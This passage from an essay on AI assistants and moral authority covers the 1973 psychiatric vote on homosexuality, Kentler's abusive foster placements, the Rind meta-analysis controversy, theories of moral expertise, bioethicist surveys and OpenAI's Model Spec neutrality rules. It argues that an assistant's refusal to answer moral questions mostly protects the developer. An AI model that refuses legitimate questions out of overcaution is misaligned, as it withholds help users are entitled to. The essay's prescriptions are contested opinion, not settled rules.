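The trustees voted 13 to none for the change, with two abstentions and four absent, according to Time's *An Instant Cure*. Charles Socarides, a New York psychiatrist who called the ruling "the medical hoax of the century", circulated a petition for a referendum of all members. Schmeck (1974), in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*, reported 5,854 votes in favour of the trustees, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. About half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote, so only about 29% of the membership endorsed the decision.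 Opponents have since objected, correctly, that a vote cannot decide a scientific question, but Drescher points out that their side asked for the vote.

The document also contained a serious mistake. Spitzer began with statements "with which hardly anyone can disagree", including that modern treatment enabled a significant proportion of gay people who wanted to change their orientation to do so. Drescher writes that nobody had ever meaningfully verified the psychoanalysts' claims of cures. The trustees kept a diagnosis for gay people who were unhappy with their orientation, which helped to legitimise attempts to change it. A version of that diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987. An assistant that had accepted the whole document because of its source would have repeated the false claim as confidently as the sound conclusion.

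Public opinion took much longer to change. *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) compiles national surveys in which 70% of American adults said in 1973 that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "always wrong", compared with 72% in 1991 and 44% in 2010. But the survey question was a moral one, and the psychiatrists had answered a different question. Anyone who believed in 1974 that gay people were sick had good reason to change his mind. A person who objected on religious grounds could accept everything in the document without contradiction, although he could no longer cite psychiatry in support.

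### Helmut Kentler's foster placements in West Berlin

From the late 1960s, Helmut Kentler, later a professor of social education in Hannover, helped youth welfare authorities place boys in West Berlin foster homes with men convicted of sexual contact with minors. Kentler argued that these men would put up with difficult boys whom nobody else would take, and in 1988 he told the Berlin government that the placements had been a success.

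They were a catastrophe for the boys. Researchers at the University of Hildesheim, whose work for the city drew on the accounts of those affected, summed up their first report in 2020 as "child endangerment under public responsibility". Kleinau, in *Wie weiter mit der Aufarbeitung*, gives the summary after their final report in 2024 as endangerment under public, professional and scientific responsibility.

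The addition reflects how many professionals the researchers found to be involved. An official answer to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, describes a network across Germany of people in academia, youth welfare and public administration who committed, supported or tolerated sexual violence against children. A notice from the science news service idw (2024) places Kentler at the centre of this network. Kappeler and Struck (2024), in *Aufklaerung verlangt Respekt*, quote what they regard as the report's central finding, that Kentler and two other men had committed sexual violence and that six further colleagues were bystanders who knew of abuse and did not treat it as a problem.

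No trial, systematic review or guideline supported Kentler's advice, so it was not a clinical consensus in any of the stronger forms. But an official who asked Kentler's respected colleagues about it might well have found that they agreed. Those colleagues belonged to the same circle, and some had a personal interest in the answer, so asking more of them would have added almost no evidence.

Most people who heard of the plan would have been appalled, and they would have been right, even if they could not cite a study. Their revulsion rested on a prediction that the men would abuse the boys and a moral judgement that nobody may expose a child to that danger to test an idea. The men's criminal convictions were good evidence for the prediction. Kentler would have needed extraordinary evidence to reject it, and even that evidence would not have answered the moral objection.

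The case doesn't show that revulsion is reliable in general. Many people at that time felt a similar revulsion towards gay men, and it led them to false beliefs about those men's mental health. The strength of the feeling can't distinguish the two cases. In Berlin, people were reacting to the danger to children who could not consent or protect themselves, whereas relations between consenting adults have no such victim.

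### The Rind meta-analysis and the vote in Congress

In July 1998, *Psychological Bulletin*, a leading journal of the American Psychological Association (not the psychiatrists' association), published a study that is still notorious. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of Assumed Properties of Child Sexual Abuse* (Rind, Tromovitch and Bauserman, 1998) combined 59 studies of college students to test whether abuse typically causes intense and lasting psychological harm. Using students avoided the bias of patient samples, the same bias that had misled psychiatrists about homosexuality.

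The students who had been abused were, on average, slightly less well adjusted than the others. They had also grown up in worse family environments, which accounted for more of the differences in adjustment than the abuse did. When studies controlled for family environment, the link between abuse and later problems was usually no longer statistically significant. Rind and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify the claim that abuse "inevitably or usually produces harm".

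They admitted that their data did not rule out harm. In a minority of cases the link remained after adjustment for family environment, and in others the studies may have been too small to detect it. Some students also reported lasting damage. A small average difference can also conceal a great deal of suffering. If abuse left one person in ten with severe lasting problems and the other nine with none, the average difference would still be modest.

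Critics attacked the methods as well as the conclusions. Dallam, Gleaves and colleagues (2001), in *The effects of child sexual abuse*, argued that college students are an unusually healthy group, that the definition of abuse was too broad, and that Rind and colleagues had misreported some of the original data. The concern about students is understandable because the people whom abuse damages most may never reach college. Rind and colleagues had anticipated it in the original article, pointing out that students reported abuse about as often as people in national samples, and of about the same severity. In a published reply, they rejected the charges of error and accused the critics of bias. The national comparison answers part of the objection about students, but it can't show how the most badly affected people fared if they were missing from the student samples.

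Most of the public anger concerned a proposal by Rind and colleagues that researchers reserve "abuse" for encounters that the young person had not wanted and had reacted to badly, and otherwise use a "value-neutral" term. They reasoned that in science the word "abuse" implies likely harm. But the acts are abuse because a child cannot consent, so the proposal does not follow from the data, even if the data are accurate. Rind and colleagues give the reason themselves near the end of the article, where they write that "lack of harmfulness does not imply lack of wrongfulness".

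The American Psychological Association responded in March 1999 that the sexual abuse of children "is wrong and harmful to its victims" and that publishing a study does not mean endorsing it. It added that most of the psychological literature finds serious and long-term negative effects. This was a better answer than either side usually gave, because it stated the moral judgement without qualification and weighed one meta-analysis against the rest of the evidence.

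The House of Representatives condemned the article's conclusions on 12 July by 355 votes to none, with 13 members answering "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Sense of Congress Rejecting Notion That Sex Between Adults and Children Is Positive* (1999). The Senate agreed to the resolution by the end of the month. The U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 107* (1999) called sexual relations between adults and children abusive and reprehensible whatever the child's state of mind. That moral judgment is correct and does not depend on a study. The resolution also called the article "severely flawed", which is a factual claim that politicians are no better placed to settle than psychiatrists are to settle a moral one. The Los Angeles Times' *Uproar Over Sexual Abuse Study Muddies the Waters*, an opinion column, defended the article's peer review and accused Congress of misunderstanding the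 message and condemning the messenger.

The resolution did urge researchers to keep studying the effects of abuse with the best methods. But it also congratulated the association for resolving to evaluate the articles it publishes "in light of their potential social, legal, and political implications". If editors turn down sound studies because of how people might use them, the published studies will agree more than the research does. Readers could then trust the literature less, even when its conclusion is true, and anyone who wants to excuse abuse could claim that journals had suppressed the evidence. The harm that abuse does is well enough supported not to need that protection. (Researchers still argue about parts of the evidence on abuse and its prevention.)

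### Checks an assistant can apply

Before relying on a consensus, an assistant should check whether the specialists agree about a fact or about a policy. This check alone addresses much of the Rind controversy, because it separates the estimate of average harm from the proposal to rename abuse.

For a factual claim, the next thing to look at is the evidence rather than how many experts support it. An assistant can usually describe the evidence in a few words. "Several randomised trials found this" and "most clinicians believe this from experience, but nobody has run a trial" are both more useful than "experts agree".

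Breadth means agreement across different disciplines, countries and kinds of data. In 1965 nearly all American psychiatrists would have called homosexuality an illness, but this agreement was narrower than it looked because most of the people studying non-patients worked in other fields. A related check is independence, which is best judged by counting separate sources of evidence instead of endorsements. If ten professional bodies all cite the same review, they count as one source. An assistant should also ask whether the experts have a personal or political stake in the answer. A stake is a reason to examine their evidence more closely, but it doesn't refute that evidence.

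Dissent is harder to interpret. The 3,810 psychiatrists who voted against the trustees were a large minority, but the trustees' decision was still right, because the dissenters' evidence came mostly from patients and they could not explain Hooker's results. The strength of a dissent depends on whether the dissenters have data that the majority can't explain. A lack of dissent doesn't always mean that experts agree. Fryer had to wear a disguise to tell his colleagues that some of them were gay, and other psychiatrists who doubted the official view may have stayed silent for similar reasons. An assistant should therefore mention serious dissent and describe the evidence for it, without giving every dissenter the same weight as the majority.

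The last check is who suffers if the experts are wrong. If the 1973 trustees had been mistaken, some people might have missed a useful treatment, but those who were unhappy with their orientation could still seek help under the new diagnosis. Keeping the old label was also harmful, since employers and officials used it to deny gay people jobs and rights. In Berlin, the risk fell entirely on boys who had not chosen it and had little power to leave, while the adults who made the decision risked almost nothing. When the people a mistake would harm have no say in the decision, an assistant should require much stronger evidence before it repeats expert reassurance. If a therapist has vouched for a man convicted of abusing children, and a parent asks whether he can safely look after a child, the assistant should tell the parent not to leave the child in his care.

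## Whether specialists or the public are better judges of right and wrong

A psychiatrist may know much better than a parent how often convicted abusers reoffend, but that doesn't necessarily make the psychiatrist a better judge of how much risk a child should bear for an abuser's sake. Some philosophers think that moral judgement, like most skills, improves with training. Others put more trust in the strong reactions that ordinary people share. Still others say that in a democracy the majority has the right to decide such questions even when it is mistaken.

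### Singer's case for moral experts

For much of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that they knew more than anyone else about right and wrong. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture on that period, quotes two of them. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false, so he thought it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer had attacked this view in 1972, as a young lecturer at Oxford, in a short article called *Moral Experts*. His argument runs roughly like this:

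1. No society has a perfect moral code, so a good person sometimes has to work out what to do.
2. Working it out takes information, a sense of which information matters, a way of combining it with one's moral views, and care that one's own wishes don't bias the result.
3. People who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have plenty of time, do this better than people who don't.
4. So they will reach soundly based conclusions more often.

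Singer's example is whether to eat meat. A person deciding this would want to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and kill them, and what a vegetarian diet does to human health and the world's food supply. He would also have to allow for his own liking for meat.

Gilbert Ryle had argued that knowing right from wrong means caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man could tell him or give the money to famine relief. A person can care about doing right and still not know which to choose, and many well-meaning people have done harm.

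The third premise is the weak one. Much of what Singer's expert knows about meat is factual, and a farmer or a vet may know it better. Having more time to think doesn't make someone an expert either. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, points out that if two people reason from the same starting points to the same conclusion, the slower one isn't more of an expert. The remaining grounds for expertise are skill in argument and freedom from bias, but there is some evidence that philosophers are no less biased than other people. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

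Singer claims less in a later account of his own work. He describes much of it as showing that common moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn someone who fails to give a similar sum that would save a child in a poor country. He admits that a reader can restore consistency either by giving more or by deciding that it is all right to let the child drown.

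Mintz-Woo defends a weaker claim to moral expertise. A "Strong Moral Expert" would know which moral position is correct and what follows from it. A "Weak Moral Expert" knows what follows from each of several positions that philosophers take seriously, but not which is true. For example, a user may hold that people are to blame only for what they control. A weak expert would point out that this excuses a man born with a cruel temperament, and ask whether the user accepts that too. The philosopher Kai Nielsen objected that lawyers, novelists and historians can reason just as carefully. Mintz-Woo agrees that other people have this skill, but replies that philosophers generally know more about moral theories and how to use them. That seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to defer to philosophers about what is wrong.

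### How anyone could recognise a moral expert

Even if strong moral experts do exist, the public would still have to find them. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but checking a moral adviser's record requires knowing which of the answers were right, and someone who already knows that hardly needs the adviser.

Cholbi adds that who counts as an expert depends on which moral theory is correct. The experts must be utilitarians if the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and Kantians if Kant was right that some duties hold whatever the results. People who disagree about the theory will therefore also disagree about whom to trust.

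There are decent replies to this. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that we can test an adviser on questions where our own judgement is good, then rely on him for harder ones. We can also take other people's word that he is reliable, which is how most of us come to trust scientists. Other philosophers would look at how life turned out for people who took his advice.

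These replies work best between people who already agree on a good deal. When specialists and the public disagree about punishment, easy questions won't show who judges better, because both sides would give the same answers, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. On the disputed questions, each side judges the other's record by its own moral views. Even looking at how people's lives turned out requires a view of what a good outcome is. So the difficulty remains on the questions an assistant would most want an expert to settle.

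### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Moral deference means adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. In 2012, Howell imagined a phone app called Google Morals that gives people the answers to moral questions they type in. It was a joke then, but people now use assistants in much the same way. Howell has no qualms about following Google Maps to a restaurant, but he thinks there is something wrong with following Google Morals, even if its answers are true.

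*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira, 2015) discusses Sarah McGrath's puzzle about why it seems strange to defer to others on moral questions. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what we think, some people should know them better than others, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than asking a geographer where Tartu is. But it does seem strange if, for example, John slaps a colleague at a seminar and his only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in that situation. McGrath presents the puzzle as a difficulty for people who believe in independent moral facts. Davia and Palmira think they can explain the strangeness: when two people know the same facts and are equally free from bias, we regard them as equals on the moral question, and it is odd to defer to an equal about anything.

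Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists several other explanations. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or one person's word can't pass it on, or trusting it damages one's character. She is best known for an explanation based on moral understanding. As Fritz describes her view in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, a person who understands why lying is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and work out what to say about a similar case. Someone who takes her pastor's word for it may know that lying is wrong but be unable to do any of these things. Hills thinks that a capable adult should aim for understanding, and that somebody else's say-so doesn't help her gain it.

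The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is better than mere knowledge. It argues that this makes relying on someone's word less than ideal, but not bad, and doesn't show that a person would do better to ignore a reliable source.

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that relying on someone's moral judgement is no more of a problem than relying on their judgement about anything else. Most of us do it whenever we ask for advice. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding, and they ask a friend because they suspect their own interest in the money is affecting their judgement. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate, so she asks someone less close to them. Advisers can also be better at seeing some things, as an experienced doctor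 is better at reading X-rays. The cases that look worst include a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa argues that we are disturbed by his needing to ask, rather than by his relying on the answer.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues for deferring to better moral judges because of the risk to other people. In his main example, as Fritz retells it, Enoch's emotions easily sway his judgement about military action, while a colleague thinks more carefully. Over the years, Enoch has repeatedly come round to the colleague's view. If he now insists on deciding for himself, other people bear the extra risk that he is wrong.

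I think the couple do nothing wrong and the man with the Google Morals app is missing something. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* accounts for both judgments by treating the case against deference as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh.

On his account, how long the deference lasts matters most. I can go on believing what you tell me about the foxes of Kamchatka on your word alone for twenty years. But if you tell me that hunting them to extinction is wrong, and your word is still my only reason for thinking so after twenty years, something is amiss.

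What the adviser supplies also matters. Howell sees little wrong with trusting someone who knows more about how animals suffer, since that is deference about facts. He is a little more troubled when a believer asks a priest how to balance two values they share, such as honesty and respect for parents, in a particular case. He is most troubled when someone adopts a new value that doesn't follow from any they already held.

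People can also respond to a specialist without deferring. Fritz distinguishes switching to the other person's belief from suspending judgement or becoming less confident, and argues that the plausible objections to deference apply only to switching. So a user who learns that most ethicists disagree with him can reasonably become less sure of his view and look at their reasons without adopting their view.

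### What 824 bioethicists think

Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, and are about as close as any profession comes to being moral experts. Hospitals and governments ask for their advice. For *Bioethicists Today* (2024), Leah Pierson and her colleagues tried to survey everyone who belonged to a US bioethics training programme or had given a talk at the 2021 or 2022 conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's national society. Of the 1,713 people they contacted, 824 (48%) completed the survey, according to Pierson's online summary, *Bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*.

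The table compares some of the survey answers with those of the American public. The public's figures come from other polls, reported in two responses to the survey, Gregg's *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (2024) and Cranston's *At the Table or On the Menu* (2024).

| Subject | Bioethicists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% say it is permissible | 7% say always acceptable, 24% in most cases |
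| Paying for organs | 15% say it is permissible | about half support it |
| Helping patients end their lives | 59% say it is permissible | about half say it is permissible |
| When personhood begins | two-thirds say at viability or later | more than half say at conception |
| Political views | 87% liberal | 25% liberal |

The gap on abortion is probably smaller than it looks. A bioethicist who thinks abortion is permissible only in some circumstances could still have answered yes, while the public poll offered more specific choices. Most bioethicists also answered that preventing a death is equally important at any age, while the public tends to put the young first, but wording may explain part of this difference. Pierson suspects that some bioethicists chose "equally important" because they were unsure, and that a yes-or-no question would have produced many more noes.

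The people in the sample were less varied than the country's population. Kusterbeck reports that 81% were white, only 4.5% were conservative, fewer than half belonged to an organised religion, and 61% had a parent with a degree beyond college.

Commentators disagree about whether the gap between bioethicists' views and the public's counts against the bioethicists. Cranston, writing for a Christian doctors' association, takes it as proof that the field has a political slant and that the consensus among bioethicists misleads lawmakers. Gregg thinks a gap is to be expected because bioethicists are trained in ethical theory, rely on research, practise balancing competing values, and can be freer of the emotional biases that affect public opinion. He would give weight to the public's view only after people had considered the evidence and arguments. Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024), in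 *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, also find it unsurprising that people who spend years on these questions end up with different views. But they warn that such people may start to moralise from an unusual position and turn common opinions into taboos. They want bioethicists to work on moral problems with the patients and clinicians who face those problems.

Pierson offers two explanations of the gap. Years of study may have changed the bioethicists' minds, which would be some reason to listen to them. Or the field may attract people who already held these views, in which case their agreement would mainly reflect who enters it. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

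A second survey suggests that training alone doesn't explain specialists' moral views. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports the answers of 200 scholars who publish in bioethics journals or help to edit them. Of the atheists, 10% disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 60.5% of the theists. On whether voluntary euthanasia is permissible, 3.7% of the atheists and 75% of the theists disagreed, though all of them know the arguments. If the field recruited more theists, its majority on euthanasia might shrink or disappear without anyone having found a new argument. The public's majorities depend on the country's religious make-up in the same way, so this gives no reason to prefer the public's answer.

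Of the same scholars, 82% would decriminalise marijuana and 85.5% reject the death penalty, two subjects that divide the public more. An assistant could report those figures accurately, but they would not show that the scholars are right, for the reason given earlier about experts who share a political outlook.

The bioethicists' professional society is cautious about speaking for them. Schonfeld (2024), writing as its president in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, notes that as many as 32,000 people may do ethics work in American hospitals and that the survey reached few of them. Some members want the society to take official positions on issues such as the criminalisation of addiction. Schonfeld resists this because members who disagreed with a position would no longer argue on equal terms.

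### Whether a moral intuition is evidence

Every argument about right and wrong relies on some judgement that isn't derived from anything else. Singer's argument about the pond depends on the reader seeing at once that it would be wrong to walk past the drowning child. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how such judgements can support a moral view. A person starts with judgements made calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, until they all fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. An intuition counts as evidence in this process, but it can be outweighed. The usual objection is that people who start from different judgements may end with different principles, and that a bigot's judgements and principles can fit together and still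 be bigoted.

Leon Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, made a bolder claim for intuition in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. He observed that nobody can fully justify the horror of incest or cannibalism by argument, and that nobody considers the horror less justified as a result. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once revolted them, but he gave no way to tell which revulsions are wise. Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people have used disgust throughout history to degrade groups including Jews, women and gay men.

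In an experiment from 2000 that they never formally published, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave about thirty American students stories designed to offend without harming anyone. In one, an adult brother and sister choose to sleep together once, using contraception, and neither regrets it. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then dropped the reason but still said they knew it was wrong, even though they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and concluded that people usually judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

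Critics doubt that the students had run out of reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people don't believe the assurance that no harm will follow, and that few of those who do believe it are left without a reason for condemning the act. The story also reveals only at the end that everything went well, and taking a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Failing to give an interviewer a reason is therefore weak evidence that a person's judgement has no basis, and an assistant should not conclude that a user has lost an argument because they got stuck.

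Joshua Greene and Singer have tried to undermine some intuitions by explaining where they come from. Their arguments share a form:

1. People have this intuition because they react to some feature of the case.
2. That feature makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition is no evidence about what is right.

Greene's best-known example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone drops a large man in front of it. In a 2009 study, about a third of participants approved of pushing him off a footbridge by hand, but about six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, even though he dies either way. Singer argues that our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, so we evolved an instinctive aversion to pushing someone but not to using a switch. Sigler (2016), in *Peter Singer et les intuitions morales*, lists this kind of research into the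 origins of morality among Singer's reasons for distrusting intuitions.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the science contributes little to the argument. The second premise, that pushing makes no moral difference, is itself a moral judgement, and people accept it because it seems obvious to them. The argument might also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, since that belief has an evolutionary history too. Singer answers that evolution can't easily explain impartial concern for strangers, so he credits it to reason. His critics are suspicious that the only intuition he exempts is the one his own theory needs.

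Debunking arguments can't replace intuition, but they suggest a way to test it, which is to change one feature of the case and see whether the reaction follows something that people on reflection think important. Condemnation of child sexual abuse easily passes this test because it follows the wrong done to the child. Revulsion at a man who is attracted to children but has never acted on it can't depend on a victim, since there isn't one, so anyone who wants to rely on that revulsion has to explain what it responds to. Often it responds to a fear of what he might do, which is a prediction that evidence can support or weaken.

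### What a majority is entitled to decide

The case for the majority need not claim that most people judge well. Jeremy Waldron gave a well-known version of it in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), and in outline it goes:

1. People disagree about right and wrong, and no argument is about to end the disagreement.
2. They still need common rules on matters such as drugs and punishment.
3. Everyone who has to live under the rules has an equal claim to help make them.
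4. So after open debate, the view with the most votes should become the rule.

An expert might object that the result will be worse than if the people who know most had decided. Gregg makes roughly this argument when he says that policymakers should give precedence to scientific and ethical expertise, though he also wants the public to take part. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't give someone authority over others. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking and still have no authority to confiscate the cigarettes.

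Likewise, the majority's authority to decide doesn't make it right. A parliament that passes a bad law by a fair vote had the right to pass it, but the law is still bad. Waldron's argument concerns only who may set common rules. When a user asks an assistant whether something is wrong, nobody is making a rule, so the majority's right to legislate doesn't entitle it to decide the answer.

The third premise also limits what a majority may do. If everyone has an equal claim to shape the rules, a majority can't use its votes to take that claim away from a group it dislikes. People have long disputed how much further a minority's protection should go. In 1959, arguing about a proposal to decriminalise sex between men, the English judge Patrick Devlin said that a society may use the criminal law to defend its shared morality, and that widespread disgust is a sign that tolerance has reached its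 limit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this would let people punish others merely for disgusting them. Singer mentions that Broad, who thought philosophers had little to tell the public, was gay and signed a letter to *The Times* in 1958 supporting decriminalisation.

A majority's opinion might still be some evidence about what is right, whatever its authority. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large group is likely to be right if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. The public is far more varied than the 824 bioethicists, which should make its errors more independent. But people in one country grow up with much the same customs, so their errors are still far from independent, and nobody can show that each of them is right that often.

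The answer also depends on whether one counts people's first opinions or their considered ones. A person who answers a pollster may be thinking about the question for the first time. James Fishkin, a political scientist, devised the deliberative poll to find out what people would conclude after more thought. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them spend a weekend talking with each other and with experts, and survey them again. The first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, was about crime. The share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. That is a factual belief, so we can infer little from the change about whether participants altered their view of what criminals deserve.

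Deliberation also has faults. Gregg notes that confident people can dominate a discussion, and that learning more sometimes makes people trust experts less. Whoever writes the briefing material also has some influence over the group's conclusions. Even so, a view that people still hold after a weekend of hearing the other side is better evidence of what they value than a ten-second answer on the phone.

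### How an assistant can use these arguments

The case for moral expertise supports letting an assistant do what Mintz-Woo's weak experts do. It can say what follows from a principle, point out that two of a user's beliefs conflict, and set out the ways to resolve the conflict. It can report that 59% of surveyed American bioethicists accept assisted dying, preferably adding that religious bioethicists are much less likely to accept it. But it has no good basis for saying that assisted dying is permissible because bioethicists think so.

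An assistant can rely on intuitions that people still hold after calmly considering the facts, so it can say that abusing a child is wrong without a theory of why. On other subjects too, it should take a user's strong reaction seriously and help them work out what the reaction is about. Telling someone that their view is "just disgust" explains very little and might be false.

An assistant should state the law accurately and acknowledge the public's right to set it, even when specialists think the law is foolish. But it should not present a poll as the answer to a moral question. Whether the public should also have a say in how assistants behave is a separate question, on which OpenAI has surveyed people's preferences.

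An assistant that gives moral answers invites moral deference, whether or not its developer intends it to. The couple in Sliwa's example asked a friend whose judgement they trusted, and they could have asked another friend next. An assistant usually has only the user's side of the story, and it gives similar advice to millions of other people. Its views come from training on other people's judgements, so the problem of recognising a moral expert applies fully to it. Experiments can test how far people adopt an assistant's moral views.

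An assistant should give its reasons along with its judgement, in a form that the user could repeat and dispute. If the girl from Sliwa's example asks whether her friends are bullying the new classmate, the assistant can say that it sounds like bullying, and that what matters is whether the classmate can make it stop and whether she is laughing too. The girl can check those things at school the next day, which the assistant can't, and she will know what to look for next time. If somebody is about to get hurt, the assistant should give its judgement first. It should tell a user who says he is on his way to beat up his neighbour not to do it, and can explain why afterwards.

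## Staying neutral, taking a side and stating uncertainty

Besides giving a judgement with reasons, an assistant can respond to a moral question by reporting only the evidence, presenting the main positions without choosing one, condemning something outright, or declining to answer. The table applies each of these responses to the invented prison programme, which replaced the last part of a prison sentence with supervised work and therapy and cut reoffending from 200 to 150 in every 1,000 people. The user has asked whether it is wrong to release people this way.

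| Way of answering | Example |
|---|---|
| Report the evidence only | "In the trial, 15% of people in the programme reoffended within two years, compared with 20% of the others." |
| Present the positions | "Supporters point to the lower reoffending. Opponents think people should serve the sentence they deserve, even at some cost in safety." |
| Give its own view | "I think it's justified, because fifty fewer reoffenders matter more than a few months in prison. You may weigh those differently." |
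| Condemn | "Yes. Letting criminals out early is an insult to their victims." |
| Decline | "I can't comment on sentencing policy." |

An answer that reports only the evidence is hard for either side to call unfair, and it suits a user who already knows what matters to them. But it doesn't answer the question, and it can favour one side without appearing to. The trial measured reoffending, not what offenders deserve, so reporting only its results makes reoffending the standard for judging the issue.

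Presenting the positions works well where informed people accept the same facts and still disagree, as they do about assisted dying. The user still makes the decision and may learn of an argument they hadn't considered. But the format implies that each position is respectable, which is false when the question is whether it is wrong to abuse a child.

If an assistant gives its own view, the user can argue with it directly, and any leaning in the model is visible instead of hidden in what it emphasizes. The main objection is that one model can push millions of people the same way on a question they are entitled to settle for themselves.

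Condemnation is sometimes the right answer. A woman who asks whether what her uncle did to her at age nine was wrong needs to hear that it was, without a survey of opinion. Condemnation does the most damage when it is aimed at the wrong target, such as someone who has a condition but has harmed no one, and who may then stop asking for help.

It makes sense for an AI assistant to decline to answer when the answer would help somebody commit a crime. But declining to answer a moral question mostly protects the developer, and it makes the user think the question is shameful or has no answer.

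### OpenAI's rules for moral questions

OpenAI first published the Model Spec, its rules for its models, in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained in much more detail what objectivity requires.

The model should answer factual questions from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. The model should clearly answer that genocide and slavery are wrong if asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal.

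OpenAI adds that where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", the model should give a straightforward answer and avoid false neutrality. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI approves the reply "Yes, of course they should!" and marks as a violation one that calls this a complex question with many perspectives. Few people need guidance on that question. In the difficult cases, one group sees no ambiguity and another sees a lot, and the Spec gives no test for deciding whose perception counts.

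OpenAI tells its model never to avoid a topic only because it is controversial, arguing that refusal is "itself a form of agenda" and favours the status quo. It also concedes that its neutrality rule may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral about things some people consider morally wrong.

In one example, a user asks whether it is bad that they take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. The reply that OpenAI approves describes the risk of overdose and addiction and suggests getting support. The reply it rejects contains much the same warnings but opens with an apology that the model "cannot in good conscience endorse" the drug use. The user hadn't asked about the model's conscience. But the approved reply doesn't quite answer the question either. "It's very dangerous" would answer it with a factual claim, without judging the user's character.

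The neutrality rule is a default that users and the businesses deploying the model can override with an explicit request. A business can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the people who use its product may not know about the instruction. A church or a drug clinic could also give its assistant a viewpoint.

### Acceptance and evidence pull apart

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI tells the model to give the strongest arguments for each and to allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On most questions, the two criteria give the same result. For example, few people believe that the Earth is flat and no good evidence supports it, so the idea warrants a sentence at most by either criterion.

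When specialists and the public disagree, weighting views by acceptance conflicts with weighting them by evidence. Suppose 80% of the public believes a treatment programme makes offenders more dangerous, but 90% of the good evidence indicates that it makes them safer. Weighting by acceptance would give the public's belief 80% of the attention, while weighting by evidence would give it 10%. If a model split the difference and gave it 45%, readers would think the evidence was nearly even and would learn nothing accurate about public opinion.

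It is also unclear whose acceptance OpenAI means. Clinicians accept some views that the public rejects, and a majority view in one country may be a minority view in another. OpenAI favours views "supported by reliable sources", which suggests it means specialists, but a reliable source on reoffending isn't necessarily a reliable source on what offenders deserve.

A better reading applies each criterion to a different part of the question. Evidence should decide how much attention a factual claim gets, however many people believe it. When no study can settle a value judgement, the number of people who hold it is a reasonable guide to whether it needs describing, though not to whether it is right. One contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an online discussion of the spec's first version, proposed something close to this. The contributor argued that presenting both sides was "not good enough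 for high stakes situations", and that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgements and tell users what follows if they hold a particular value. The contributor allowed that values everyone shares might not need this treatment.

### What the rules imply for the Gemini question

McCormick's question to Gemini, "Is pedophilia wrong", tests the rules well because the word has two meanings.

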